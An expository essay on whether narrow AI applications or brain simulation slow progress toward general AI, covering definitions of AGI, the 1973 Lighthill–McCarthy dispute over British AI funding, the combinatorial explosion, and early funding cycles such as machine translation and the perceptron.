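# Do narrow applications or brain simulation hold back progress toward general artificial intelligence?

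## What the complaint says and what its terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people. Its founders in the 1950s wanted a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Most researchers since then have worked on smaller targets, such as programs that read handwriting, play chess or spot stolen credit cards, and some have built computer models of the brain. Since the 1970s, a minority has complained that these choices hold the field back. They regard general intelligence as AI's central problem and doubt that commercial programs or brain models bring a solution much closer.

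John McCarthy, who helped found the field, made an early version of the complaint. James Lighthill, a British hydrodynamicist, had sorted AI research in a 1973 report into applications, studies of the nervous system and a "bridge" between the two. McCarthy objected in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that this left out the main scientific work, studying the structure of information and of problem solving independently of the application and of how animals or people solve problems. Four decades later, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) made nearly the same complaint in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, writing that the AI movement began with broad intelligence as its aim and then "largely settled for research into narrow AI systems".

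These later critics used the name artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, writes that a few dissidents rallied around the name in the 1990s, during an "AI winter", a period when disappointment leads to sharp cuts in funding and interest. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls that people thought anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was "a nutcase".

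### General AI and narrow applications

General AI, often called AGI in the literature, is a system that can learn and perform most of the intellectual tasks people can, including ones its makers did not build it for. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who suggested it in 2001 for a book by Goertzel. The book's definition already included the ability to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when it was created.

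That condition excludes systems that are merely large. *What is AGI?*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" made by joining the best special-purpose programs into one. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. It falls short of general intelligence because it could not necessarily take on an arbitrary new problem, or use in one field what it had learned in another. Uneven ability does not disqualify it, since individual people are also better at some tasks than others.

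Researchers disagree about how good a general system has to be. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, proposed an "employment test", which a machine would pass if it could do the jobs people are paid to do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures how close a system comes with tests modelled on those psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with a zero in one of the ten areas tested.

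How well a system performs is separate from how many things it can do. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists rival definitions, including one in which performance is the depth of a system's capabilities and generality is their breadth. Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" in a scheme that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The scheme has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found that too coarse and proposed five.

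A narrow application is a system built for one task or one field of use, which puts it at the low end of that range. Many narrow systems were never products, although the word "application" suggests a product, and the difference matters a good deal.

These definitions cover what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. Burnell and colleagues say this explicitly about their list of ten mental faculties. Both a faithful copy of a human brain and a machine that has nothing in common with a brain could therefore count as general AI.

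### Borrowing from the brain and copying it

The field's vocabulary makes it easy to overestimate how much AI research copies the brain. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds the results and passes on a value that depends on the sum. The computer sets the weights during training, adjusting them a little at a time so that the network's outputs move closer to the desired ones. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to answer requests and carry out tasks.

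Networks of this kind are brain-inspired AI, which borrows an idea from neuroscience without trying to reproduce a real nervous system, so training a larger language model does not simulate a larger brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) grades models by how closely they resemble real brains. Ordinary artificial networks rank at or near the bottom on most measures. For example, they have one type of neuron, while a brain has many, and they do not model time.

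A psychological model of thinking represents mental steps, such as holding an item in memory or choosing a subgoal, and its parts need not correspond to neurons. Psychologists judge it by whether it solves problems and makes mistakes the way people do. McCarthy thought that AI had helped psychology more than neurophysiology, because it gave psychologists models with internal data structures that nobody can observe directly. Such models could produce behaviour that theories limited to observable stimuli and responses could not.

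A brain simulation is a computer model of neurons and their connections, meant to reproduce the activity of a nervous system. Many simulations start from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, describes the largest whole-brain connectome so far. The team cut the nervous system of a male fruit fly into extremely thin slices and scanned them with electron microscopes. Software then stitched the images into a three-dimensional map, and people corrected its errors. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. The map contains 166,700 neurons. *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, reports 124 million synaptic connections, the junctions at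 which neurons pass signals.

A connectome is a wiring diagram and is not enough on its own to run a simulation. According to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), it gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or what electrical properties each neuron has. Anyone who wants a working simulation has to take those values from other experiments, fit them to data, or guess them.

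Brain emulation is the most demanding of these projects: a simulation faithful enough to behave as the particular brain it copies would. Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to produce the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a model that fails is a language model trained on one person's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. (Zanichelli and colleagues call the diary model a "simulation" of its author, because they use that word for anything that matches outputs. It contains no model of the author's neurons, so it is not a brain simulation in the usual sense.)

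Convincing behaviour is also weak evidence that an emulation has succeeded. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) linked a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked like a real fly, but the researchers said it was biologically meaningless and taught them nothing about either animal.

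### The argument

With the terms in place, the complaint comes out as an argument with three premises:

1. Most of the effort in AI goes into applications or into models of the brain.
2. The results of that work do not add up to general intelligence.
3. The same effort, spent directly on general problems, would have achieved more.

Therefore the present focus slows progress toward general AI.

Premise 1 can be checked by counting people and money, though the count depends on which systems one calls applications. Premise 2 is technical, and the Kludge AI only partly illustrates it. The example makes it plausible that a bundle of narrow programs is not a general one, but it leaves open whether their builders learned something that a general system would need. Premise 3 is the hardest to check, because nobody can rerun the field's history with different priorities. The nearest substitute is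 the record of the researchers who did work directly on generality.

Premises 1 and 3 are enough for the conclusion. If direct work would have achieved more, then the focus on other work held back progress, even if that other work also helped. Premise 2 mostly serves as a reason to believe premise 3. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that the effort could have gone to direct work instead. A bank that pays for fraud detection might not have paid for research on general intelligence.

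The complaint that applications or brain models "limit progress" can mean either of two things. The diversion claim is that a line of work slows general AI by taking people and money from it. The dead-end claim is that a line of work cannot lead to general AI however far anyone pursues it. Evidence on the diversion claim comes from budgets, hiring and careers, and from whether successful applications bring in more money than they take away. The dead-end claim depends instead on technical results, such as whether skill at one task carries over to others, or whether a more detailed brain simulation is any more capable.

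Someone could accept one claim and reject the other. Brain emulation might be a dead end for AI and still divert very few people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly toward it, and probably no more than 5,000 even with neighbouring specialties included. Applied research might eventually lead to general AI, but more slowly than direct work would have, which would make it a diversion but not a dead end.

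Some researchers reject the goal of general AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI does not need to be general to be powerful, and that human ability, the usual yardstick, is not truly general. If that is right, slower progress toward general AI may be no great loss, but whether narrow applications or brain simulation slow it is a separate question.

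### Four test cases

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Adams and colleagues note that it could not apply its skill to any other kind of problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. Deep Blue is therefore narrow, though it is less clear whether it belongs with saleable applications. McCarthy complained that Lighthill had classed computer chess as an application when researchers often worked on it to study the structure of intelligent behaviour. The definition of a narrow application depends only on the system, so a chess program is narrow even if its author hoped to learn something general from it.

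A fraud detector fits the complaint better. A typical one learns from a large file of past card payments, some of them marked as fraudulent, and scores how suspicious each new payment looks. It is narrow and commercial, and training it on more payments will not turn it into general AI. The dead-end claim is therefore true of the product, but this doesn't show that the method is a dead end. Engineers can train a fraud detector by adjusting the weights of a neural network, and developers train language models in the same basic way.

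Language models sold as products are a problem for a simple version of premise 1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as a commercial system in September 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar environments without telling it the goal, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. No narrow application has results like these. A system is narrow if it can do only a limited range of things, whether or not it is sold commercially, so a critic who counts all commercial spending as spending on narrow AI will get premise 1 badly wrong.

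Developers train such a model on a single task, predicting the next word, which is about as specific as playing chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that this task is special because doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so people can ask the model to do an open-ended range of things. He thinks general AI arrived with the early language models. Goertzel and Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, disagree; Bach says that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet first. No test can currently settle the matter because, as the AGI Society observes, researchers have not agreed on one. Still, by the definition used above, Astra is far closer to general AI than to a narrow application.

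The last case is a simulated fly brain. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 127,400 simplified neurons, built from an earlier connectome. The model correctly predicted many of the cells that make a fly extend its feeding tube, but it leaves out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that alters how neurons respond. It is a brain simulation but falls well short of an emulation. It is not a narrow application either, because Shiu and colleagues built it to answer a neuroscience question, how the circuits for feeding and grooming work, and not to perform a task for a user. A critic who counts the project as a diversion from general AI would have to show that the researchers or their funders would otherwise have been working on AI.

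## The 1973 dispute between James Lighthill and John McCarthy

Lighthill wrote his report for the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain. The council was receiving more and more grant applications in AI, and the leading British groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an outside opinion and asked Lighthill, a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge who had never worked on AI. Lighthill spent about two months reading and consulting researchers, and warned in *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) that the result was no more than a "highly personal view".

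The council published the report in 1973 with comments by four British scientists, and McCarthy responded separately. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, on a website about the history of a British computing laboratory, reproduces the council's volume.

Lighthill wanted AI researchers to work on either practical applications or the study of the brain, because he thought that work on intelligence in general had the worst record of the three. Later critics deplore the focus he recommended. McCarthy thought that the general work was the purpose of the field.

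### Lighthill's case

Lighthill's category A, "advanced automation", covers attempts to replace people with machines for specific purposes, such as reading handwriting, translating, assembling products or proving theorems. Category C is the computer-based study of the central nervous system. It is much broader than brain simulation because it includes psychological models of memory or language as well as models of particular brain areas.

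Between them he put category B, for "bridge" and also for "building robots". He used the word "robot" oddly, for any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job. A chess program was therefore a robot, and a mechanical arm on an assembly line was not. (McCarthy's complaint that Lighthill had classed computer chess as an application seems to be a slip. Lighthill discusses chess at length under category B.)

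His argument runs as follows:

1. Categories A and C have clear aims, and each has some respectable results.
2. Category B has no comparable aim of its own, so only its contributions to A and C can justify it.
3. It has contributed little, and its own programs have disappointed.
4. Without a working bridge, A and C are separate subjects, and AI is not one coherent field.

Lighthill did not think categories A and C were flourishing. He noted that an automatic landing system for aircraft, which outperformed human pilots, used classical control engineering and no AI. The regulator had certified it only after demanding evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million. Meanwhile, AI work on speech recognition and machine translation had used up large sums and produced very little. His best example of success in category A was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds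 from mass-spectrometer readings. Its designers had studied the chemistry in great detail and built that knowledge in. Lighthill saw this as the general pattern, with programs succeeding when their designers supplied plenty of knowledge about one problem and failing when the designers aimed at generality. In category C, he thought psychology had gained the most, because computer models showed which theories of the mind could be made to work at all.

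Category B looked much worse to Lighthill. Robots needed a great deal of computer time just to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes. After some 25 years of work, the best chess programs played only as well as a decent county amateur. Programs meant to solve problems of any kind had always performed poorly on actual problems, and he wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

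A successful recent program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was a difficult case for Lighthill. It could discuss a simulated table top in ordinary English, stack its blocks on request and answer questions about what it had done. Lighthill admired the work but pointed out that even this tiny world needed a large computer and that the conversation was slow. He thought the program contributed mainly to the psychology of language, which belongs to category C. This makes the third step hard to test, because category B will always look barren if its successes are counted as category C. Lighthill also acknowledged a good deal of "spin-off" from A and B into programming languages, so "little" was a matter of judgement.

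The second step matters more than the third. If general work on intelligence is a science with its own questions, a poor record of helping engineers and psychologists is not a reason to reject it, just as it would not be a reason to reject pure mathematics.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one technical cause of the field's disappointments, which was that researchers had not recognised the implications of the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a problem by trying sequences of *r* steps, with *n* choices at each step, faces *n*^*r* possible sequences.

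Chess shows how fast this grows. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves. The table gives the number of lines of play a program must examine if it considers all the legal moves in each position, and if it considers only five.

| Moves ahead, counting both players' | All 35 moves | Only 5 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 25 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 625 |
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 15,625 |
| 8 | about 2.25 trillion | 390,625 |

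A computer that examines a million lines a second would need a second and a half to look four moves ahead, and 26 days to look eight moves ahead. A computer a thousand times as fast would see only about two moves further in the same time, since two more moves multiply the work by 1,225. Lighthill made the same point about theorem-proving programs, where the combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled out any gain in computing power.

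The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb about where to look. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist and one of the four commentators, gave two examples that don't always work, which were looking for a letter from the council in the file with the council's name on it and getting from Cambridge to Edinburgh by going to London first. A chess heuristic that keeps only the five most promising moves at each turn cuts the eight-move search from 2.25 trillion lines to fewer than 400,000, but the best move may be one of the thirty it ignores.

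Another method, alpha-beta pruning, saves work without that risk. Once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the opponent's other replies to that move. If it happens to examine the best moves first, it searches only about 3 million lines to look eight moves ahead, and it still picks the same move as a full search. The number of lines still grows exponentially with depth, but in this ideal case the program can look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of work.

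Lighthill took "heuristics" to mean knowledge from human experience stored in a program, and he concluded that people were supplying the intelligence and the computer only the speed. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, another of the commentators, thought this objection irrelevant, because researchers learn about intelligence by working out how to express such knowledge and use it. He admitted that no solution was in sight for the harder problem of getting a program to develop its own heuristics for a new subject.

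McCarthy added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that heuristics were their standard answer to it, though some had briefly expected too much of general-purpose ones. The explosion is a good argument against blind search, which almost nobody was defending. In 1973 it was an open question whether machines could acquire the knowledge that makes search manageable, and Lighthill had no proof that they could not.

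### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy attacked the second step by objecting that the three categories left out the study of problem solving for its own sake. He used four ideas to support his claim that such a study was possible.

McCarthy began with the world in which thinking takes place. Objects exist and move, actions have partly known effects, and anything with goals has only partial information. Much of this is the same for an animal, a person or a machine, so a researcher can ask how to represent such a world without first deciding which of them will use the representation.

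McCarthy also held that the methods needed to solve a problem depend more on the problem than on the solver. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Any solver also has to pick out the relevant part of its past experience and divide a problem into parts it can think about separately.

The third idea was that researchers have to find out by experiment which methods a class of problems needs. McCarthy's example was chess. Lighthill had written that a chess program's knowledge is in its evaluation function, the formula that scores the positions at the end of each line of play, and the first chess programmers had assumed the same. Experience with working programs showed that choosing which lines to examine mattered more, because a program that blundered had usually failed to examine the right line.

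Finally, McCarthy argued that researchers should choose test problems for what they reveal about methods. Chess had taught the field a lot about searching through possibilities, and he expected master-level play to also require recognising patterns and applying chess ideas to them. He quoted a Soviet colleague who had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is convenient. *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), his notes for an earlier televised debate with Lighthill, makes the same comparison and asks whether Lighthill would advocate doing genetics on elephants.

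McCarthy's answer about automatic landing bears on whether applications lead toward general intelligence. He agreed that nobody should use AI to land an airliner at an airport, where radio signals give the aircraft's exact position and the runway is straight and clear. To land on an unprepared dirt strip, however, a system would have to find the strip by sight, distinguish it from a road and watch for cows and potholes. Engineers had solved the commercial problem by arranging the surroundings so that the aircraft needed very little intelligence. This was excellent engineering, but it did not help solve the general problem.

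McCarthy also criticised his own field for what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which a researcher gets a machine to do something new and publishes the fact, often without properly explaining how the program works. For example, a newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves of games between chess programs as if the players were people whose thoughts nobody could inspect. McCarthy wanted to know why a program had missed the right move and how a later one might recognise that kind of position.

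McCarthy also complained about mathematicians who studied only what existing mathematics could express. Other researchers had invented general schemes of intelligence, such as the General Problem Solver, and published predictions that the schemes then failed to meet. He expected that one such scheme would probably prove adequate eventually, but he asked the inventors to be more guarded. Overall, he judged AI "only moderately successful" so far, progressing faster than most social sciences and more slowly than many physical sciences.

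McCarthy successfully challenged Lighthill's classification by identifying questions that belong to neither engineering nor biology, and his chess example shows that experiments could answer some of them. He gave much weaker support for the claim that direct work on general intelligence yields useful results, so a funder could accept everything he said about the field's aims and still hesitate to fund it. He conceded that AI's practical contributions had so far been mostly peripheral to its central ideas. He also thought that useful by-products such as time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once, could have appeared without AI.

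### The replies from British scientists

Sutherland, a professor at Sussex, made the fullest defence of category B in the council's volume. He proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, whose aim was to discover the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour. He also thought Lighthill had the flow of ideas backwards, because nearly all the important new concepts, and the programming languages that went with them, had come from basic research and spread to the other two categories.

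Sutherland's explanation of why this should be so is an early version of the diversion claim. He argued that someone automating a task has a duty to find the cheapest solution, which may be intellectually dull, and is under too much pressure to think about general problems. A researcher modelling the brain has to reproduce the human limit of about seven items in short-term memory, even though that limit may have nothing to do with what makes intelligence possible. Sutherland concluded that supporting applications alone would be a disaster, and that without basic research both applications and brain modelling would run short of ideas and trained people.

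McCarthy defended robots on similar grounds. A researcher who types a neat description of a scene into a computer has already done much of the work of seeing it. Laboratories discovered how messy real images are only when they connected cameras to their programs.

Sutherland was much less impressed by British work. He thought much of it was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and that it was not worth spending a large sum such as £1 million immediately because Britain had too few first-class researchers to use it. He suggested sending young people to the United States, bringing Americans to Britain, and supporting any individual of real ability for five to seven years.

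Needham largely agreed with Lighthill and criticised Sutherland's history. He wrote that backtracking, in which a program that hits a dead end returns to an earlier choice and tries another, was already an old technique. He added that machine translation researchers had known for at least sixteen years that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning. In his view, AI researchers had presented such ideas attractively but had not invented all of them.

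Needham joked that there was room between applications and psychology if researchers wanted to make machines do "complicated and useless things". Yet he accepted that some general principles existed, and named a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael. It shows that a program searching for the shortest path can be guided by estimates of the remaining distance and still find that path, if the estimates are never too high. Needham did not expect many more such results. He thought AI was too varied for a single funding policy, whether generous or hostile.

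Christopher Longuet-Higgins had given up theoretical chemistry at Cambridge to study the mind with computers at Edinburgh. He agreed with Lighthill on the main point, believing that AI's chief scientific value was what it revealed about human thought. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, places him firmly on Lighthill's side, but Longuet-Higgins's comment also criticized Lighthill, who he thought cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. He predicted that programs expressing theories of language or vision would be more valuable than mathematical models of the brain, and proposed the name "cognitive science" for this work.

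Longuet-Higgins also had some sympathy for Sutherland's basic research. To him, proving a theorem, planning a chess strategy, following one voice at a cocktail party and reading an aunt's handwriting all seemed to need the same general skill, the ability to "integrate in a flash a wide range of knowledge and experience". If he was right, there was a general skill to study, and a program built for only one of these tasks might miss it.

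Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, had the most to lose. He compared his robots to wind tunnels. The bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight, he argued, is aerodynamics rather than the building of wind tunnels, which are equipment for testing aerodynamic theory. Robots were likewise equipment for testing a theory of intelligence, which he admitted was still primitive.

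Michie also objected to Lighthill's procedure. Lighthill listed McCarthy and other leading Americans among his sources, but according to Michie he had only read their papers and had not asked for their views. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. He was not a disinterested witness, since much of the rest of his comment argued for buying an American computer. He explained that British groups without a compatible machine could not run the programs and languages that American laboratories had already written.

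### The televised debate and the archives

In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London. A programme note, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, lists the other speakers as McCarthy, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory. The motion suited Lighthill because it is much easier to argue against a general-purpose robot than against a science of problem solving.

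According to his notes, McCarthy planned to argue that Lighthill could be refuted simply by showing that there were real questions about intellectual mechanisms that experiments could answer. He also asked why anyone should declare failure after 25 years when the task might take far longer. Lighthill had wondered in his report whether men built robots to make up for being unable to bear children, and McCarthy's prepared answer was that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist judge AI.

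In a letter to the producer of the broadcast, McCarthy (1974) called the editing fair but regretted that it had cut a dig at Lighthill, who had said that hydrodynamics, his own subject, was also to some extent played out. McCarthy thought physicists and mathematicians could have used that remark to calibrate Lighthill's pessimism about AI.

After going through Lighthill's and Michie's papers, the historian Jon Agar (2020) argued in *What is science for?* that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Someone with that view would be suspicious of a category of work with no immediate user before examining its results. Agar also found that the council had given Lighthill an early steer, although it presented the report as independent.

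Awkwardly for Michie, Lighthill's scheme closely resembles one that Michie had drawn in a 1964 survey for the council. Michie drew the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, computer studies of the nervous system at the other, and a bridge marked with a question mark between them. Agar thinks the two are so alike that Lighthill must have taken his scheme from Michie's, directly or at second hand. McCarthy complained that Lighthill's map had no separate place for the general study of intelligence, but he could have said much the same of Michie's, which put "machine intelligence" inside the automation end, near the bridge.

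These findings explain why Lighthill saw the field as he did, but they do not show that he was wrong. Sutherland had said of the robot builders that a scientist's motives have no bearing on the value of the work, and the same applies to Lighthill. The council's guidance to him is more damaging, because it weakens the report's authority as an outsider's fresh look.

### What the report did to funding

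Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that money for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly" as a result of the report. Chilton Computing, in a milder account, describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, but says that AI research continued. The next attempt at a major programme came in September 1982, when a review meeting proposed work on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which the government's Alvey programme took up.

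Agar quotes Lighthill as claiming, years later, that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh by allowing the university to reorganise the work and sideline Michie. This recollection is self-serving, but earlier events give it some support. Bushell recounts that Gregory had left Edinburgh in 1970 and that the remaining researchers were quarrelling over administration and access to computers. The council was already worried about AI's results and costs before it asked Lighthill for a report.

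Lighthill made no costed recommendations. The safest conclusion is that his report gave sceptical funders a respectable reason to hold back money, and that basic research in Britain suffered for roughly ten years. It is hard to say how much of this loss would have happened anyway, particularly as American funders also cut AI budgets in the 1970s for their own reasons.

The episode gives some support to the complaint that general research was neglected, since a funder clearly lost faith in the general work while still approving of applications and brain studies. But it is poor evidence that this delayed general AI by much, because the United States kept up a far larger effort and also had no general AI by the end of the century.

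### Lighthill's 25-year forecast

Lighthill ended with a forecast for the next 25 years, to 1997. Applied work would become more specialised and draw closer to the industries that used it, while brain and mind studies would draw closer to neurobiology and psychology. Work meant to bridge the two would lose prestige and then money, and the field would split in two. He also reported that researchers generally believed no highly general system able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century.

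Much of Lighthill's prediction came true. No general system existed by 2000, and Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was the kind of specialised system he favoured. The critics who took up the name AGI agree with him that the field was moving toward specialised work, although they deplore it.

Lighthill helped make his own prediction come true. In a report to the council that funded basic research, he predicted that this research would lose prestige and funding, and he knew that the council's decisions would shape the field's future in Britain.

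The split did not happen. Cognitive science became a subject in its own right, much as Longuet-Higgins had hoped, but AI kept its name and its shared methods. When British funders returned to the field in the 1980s, they backed "knowledge-based systems" as a broad programme, which fits Lighthill's view that programs need a lot of knowledge but not his view that the field would break up into separate specialisms. A 1986 interview with him was nevertheless titled "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast". He had a fair claim to this on specialisation, but not on the break-up of the field.

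Later developments have gone against the reasoning behind the forecast. Lighthill treated translation, theorem proving and the search for information as separate applications, each of which needed its own experts to put in detailed knowledge. A single language model now does all three. He was right that such tasks require an enormous amount of knowledge, but the model learns most of it from text during training, without specialists having to write it in. Programs have also learned their own heuristics, which Sutherland saw no way to achieve in 1972. AlphaGo, for instance, used records of human games and games against itself to learn which moves were worth examining.

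McCarthy did not foresee this route either. He reported that most AI researchers expected to need better ways of representing knowledge before machines could learn much on their own. Language model developers worked in the opposite order. They trained networks on huge amounts of text, and the networks formed internal representations that researchers are still trying to understand.

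## What AI's booms and disappointments show

Several times since the 1950s, funders have rushed money into some branch of AI and withdrawn it when the results disappointed, as Britain did after the Lighthill report. In the debate over general AI, critics of applied work point to the 1980s, when an industry grew up around narrow commercial programs and then shrank. Defenders of applied work point to the 1950s and 1960s, when famous researchers predicted thinking machines within a generation.

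| Cycle | Promise | Kind of promise | Result | What lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1954–1966 | Readable English versions of Russian technical papers | Narrow | Error-filled text that people had to correct | US translation projects |
| The perceptron, an early neural network, 1958–1969 | A machine that learns to see, and later to talk and translate | Brain-inspired and general | Simple visual distinctions | Neural network research |
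| US military research, 1970s | Programs that understand continuous speech | Narrow | A programme that many people judged a failure | Speech research, and basic work with no military use |
| Expert systems, 1980s | Programs that match specialists in one field | Narrow | Some profitable systems, expensive to maintain | Start-ups, corporate AI groups and makers of special computers |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1981–1992 | Computers that reason and handle ordinary language | Broad | Parallel computers with few commercial uses | Little before the planned end |

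### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

For about a decade, the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency paid for research on machine translation, mainly so that Americans could read Soviet science. In 1964 they had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the eventual aim was to produce English that readers could not distinguish from an American scientist's writing.

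In January 1954, a translation program from Georgetown University and IBM looked very good in a demonstration, producing sentences such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil." Ten years later, four systems translated a Russian article on space biology, and the results were harder to read than the 1954 sentences. One system printed alternative meanings side by side, so a list of seeds included "onion/bow", two meanings of the same Russian word. Another translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Physics readers who used one system's raw output worked 21% more slowly and understood 29% less than readers of a human translation. When the Georgetown researchers had people correct the output, the process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

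Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, thought the field had hit a "semantic barrier" and that a program would translate adequately only when it could understand the text. To reject "bow" in the onion example, a translator has to know that an article about seeds is more likely to mention vegetables than weapons, and the next sentence will need some other piece of everyday knowledge. So keeping even the narrow promise of machine translation required something much closer to general ability.

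The committee distinguished two reasons to fund such work, its intellectual interest and its practical value. It judged translation research by its practical value, because that was why the agencies had paid for most of it. There was also no shortage of human translators. About 500 were looking for work through the federal employment office in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators.

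ALPAC still wanted research to continue "in the name of science". Pierce asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, not counting work aimed at immediate applications. This was nearly the opposite of Lighthill's advice seven years later. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy committee that reviewed the report, passed on Pierce's statement in a letter. He explained that it was prompted by a fear that the report, read alone, might lead agencies to stop funding the basic research too.

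There was some reason for this fear. Nelson (1967) reported that only a few American institutions still had translation projects. Hutchins (1996) writes that substantial US funding disappeared for some twenty years and that interest in the subject became almost shameful. But he also corrects parts of the usual account. Projects in Michigan and Texas continued into the 1970s, and Georgetown had received no funding since 1963, three years before the ALPAC report. He thinks the government had spent perhaps $12 to $13 million on American translation research, well below the $20 million that the report gave for translation and related subjects.

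Hutchins considers the comparison with 1954 unfair, since the early program handled only a restricted set of sentences and the later ones faced unprepared text. This is a fair defense of the later systems, but it also means that the 1954 audience learned almost nothing from the demonstration about how well machines would translate real documents.

### The perceptron

The perceptron came with a much bigger promise. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, designed it as a brain-inspired machine that learned to sort images. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes the version his team built, the Mark I, as a room-size device with 400 light sensors. It learned by changing the weights of its connections after a wrong answer.

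The US Navy's research office, which paid for the perceptron project, announced it to reporters in July 1958. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes the *New York Times* report that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a simulation of the perceptron on an ordinary computer only learned whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view, and got 97 out of 100 correct. Olazaran notes that it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size, because it compared images by how much they overlapped and ignored their shapes.

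Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and he discussed the machine's limits in his technical work. But he had told the *Times* that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that translating speech was only one more step beyond that, though a difficult one. Marshall Yovits, who managed the Navy's grant, told Olazaran that a government agency needed press coverage to keep public support.

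Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published the best-known criticism in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They proved that a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable weights has strict limits. The smallest example has two dots, each either dark (1) or light (0). A unit multiplies the two values by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and answers yes if the sum is above a threshold *t*. Suppose it should answer yes when exactly one dot is dark:

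- With no dark dots the sum is 0 and the answer should be no, so *t* must be at least 0.
- With one dark dot the answer should be yes, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*.
- With two dark dots the sum is *w*₁ + *w*₂, which is greater than 2*t* and therefore greater than *t*. The unit answers yes when it should answer no.

No choice of weights works, so training cannot help. A second layer of units would solve the problem, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train several layers. Minsky and Papert doubted that more layers would help much. Olazaran points out that this was an intuitive judgement their proofs did not cover, yet other researchers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general.

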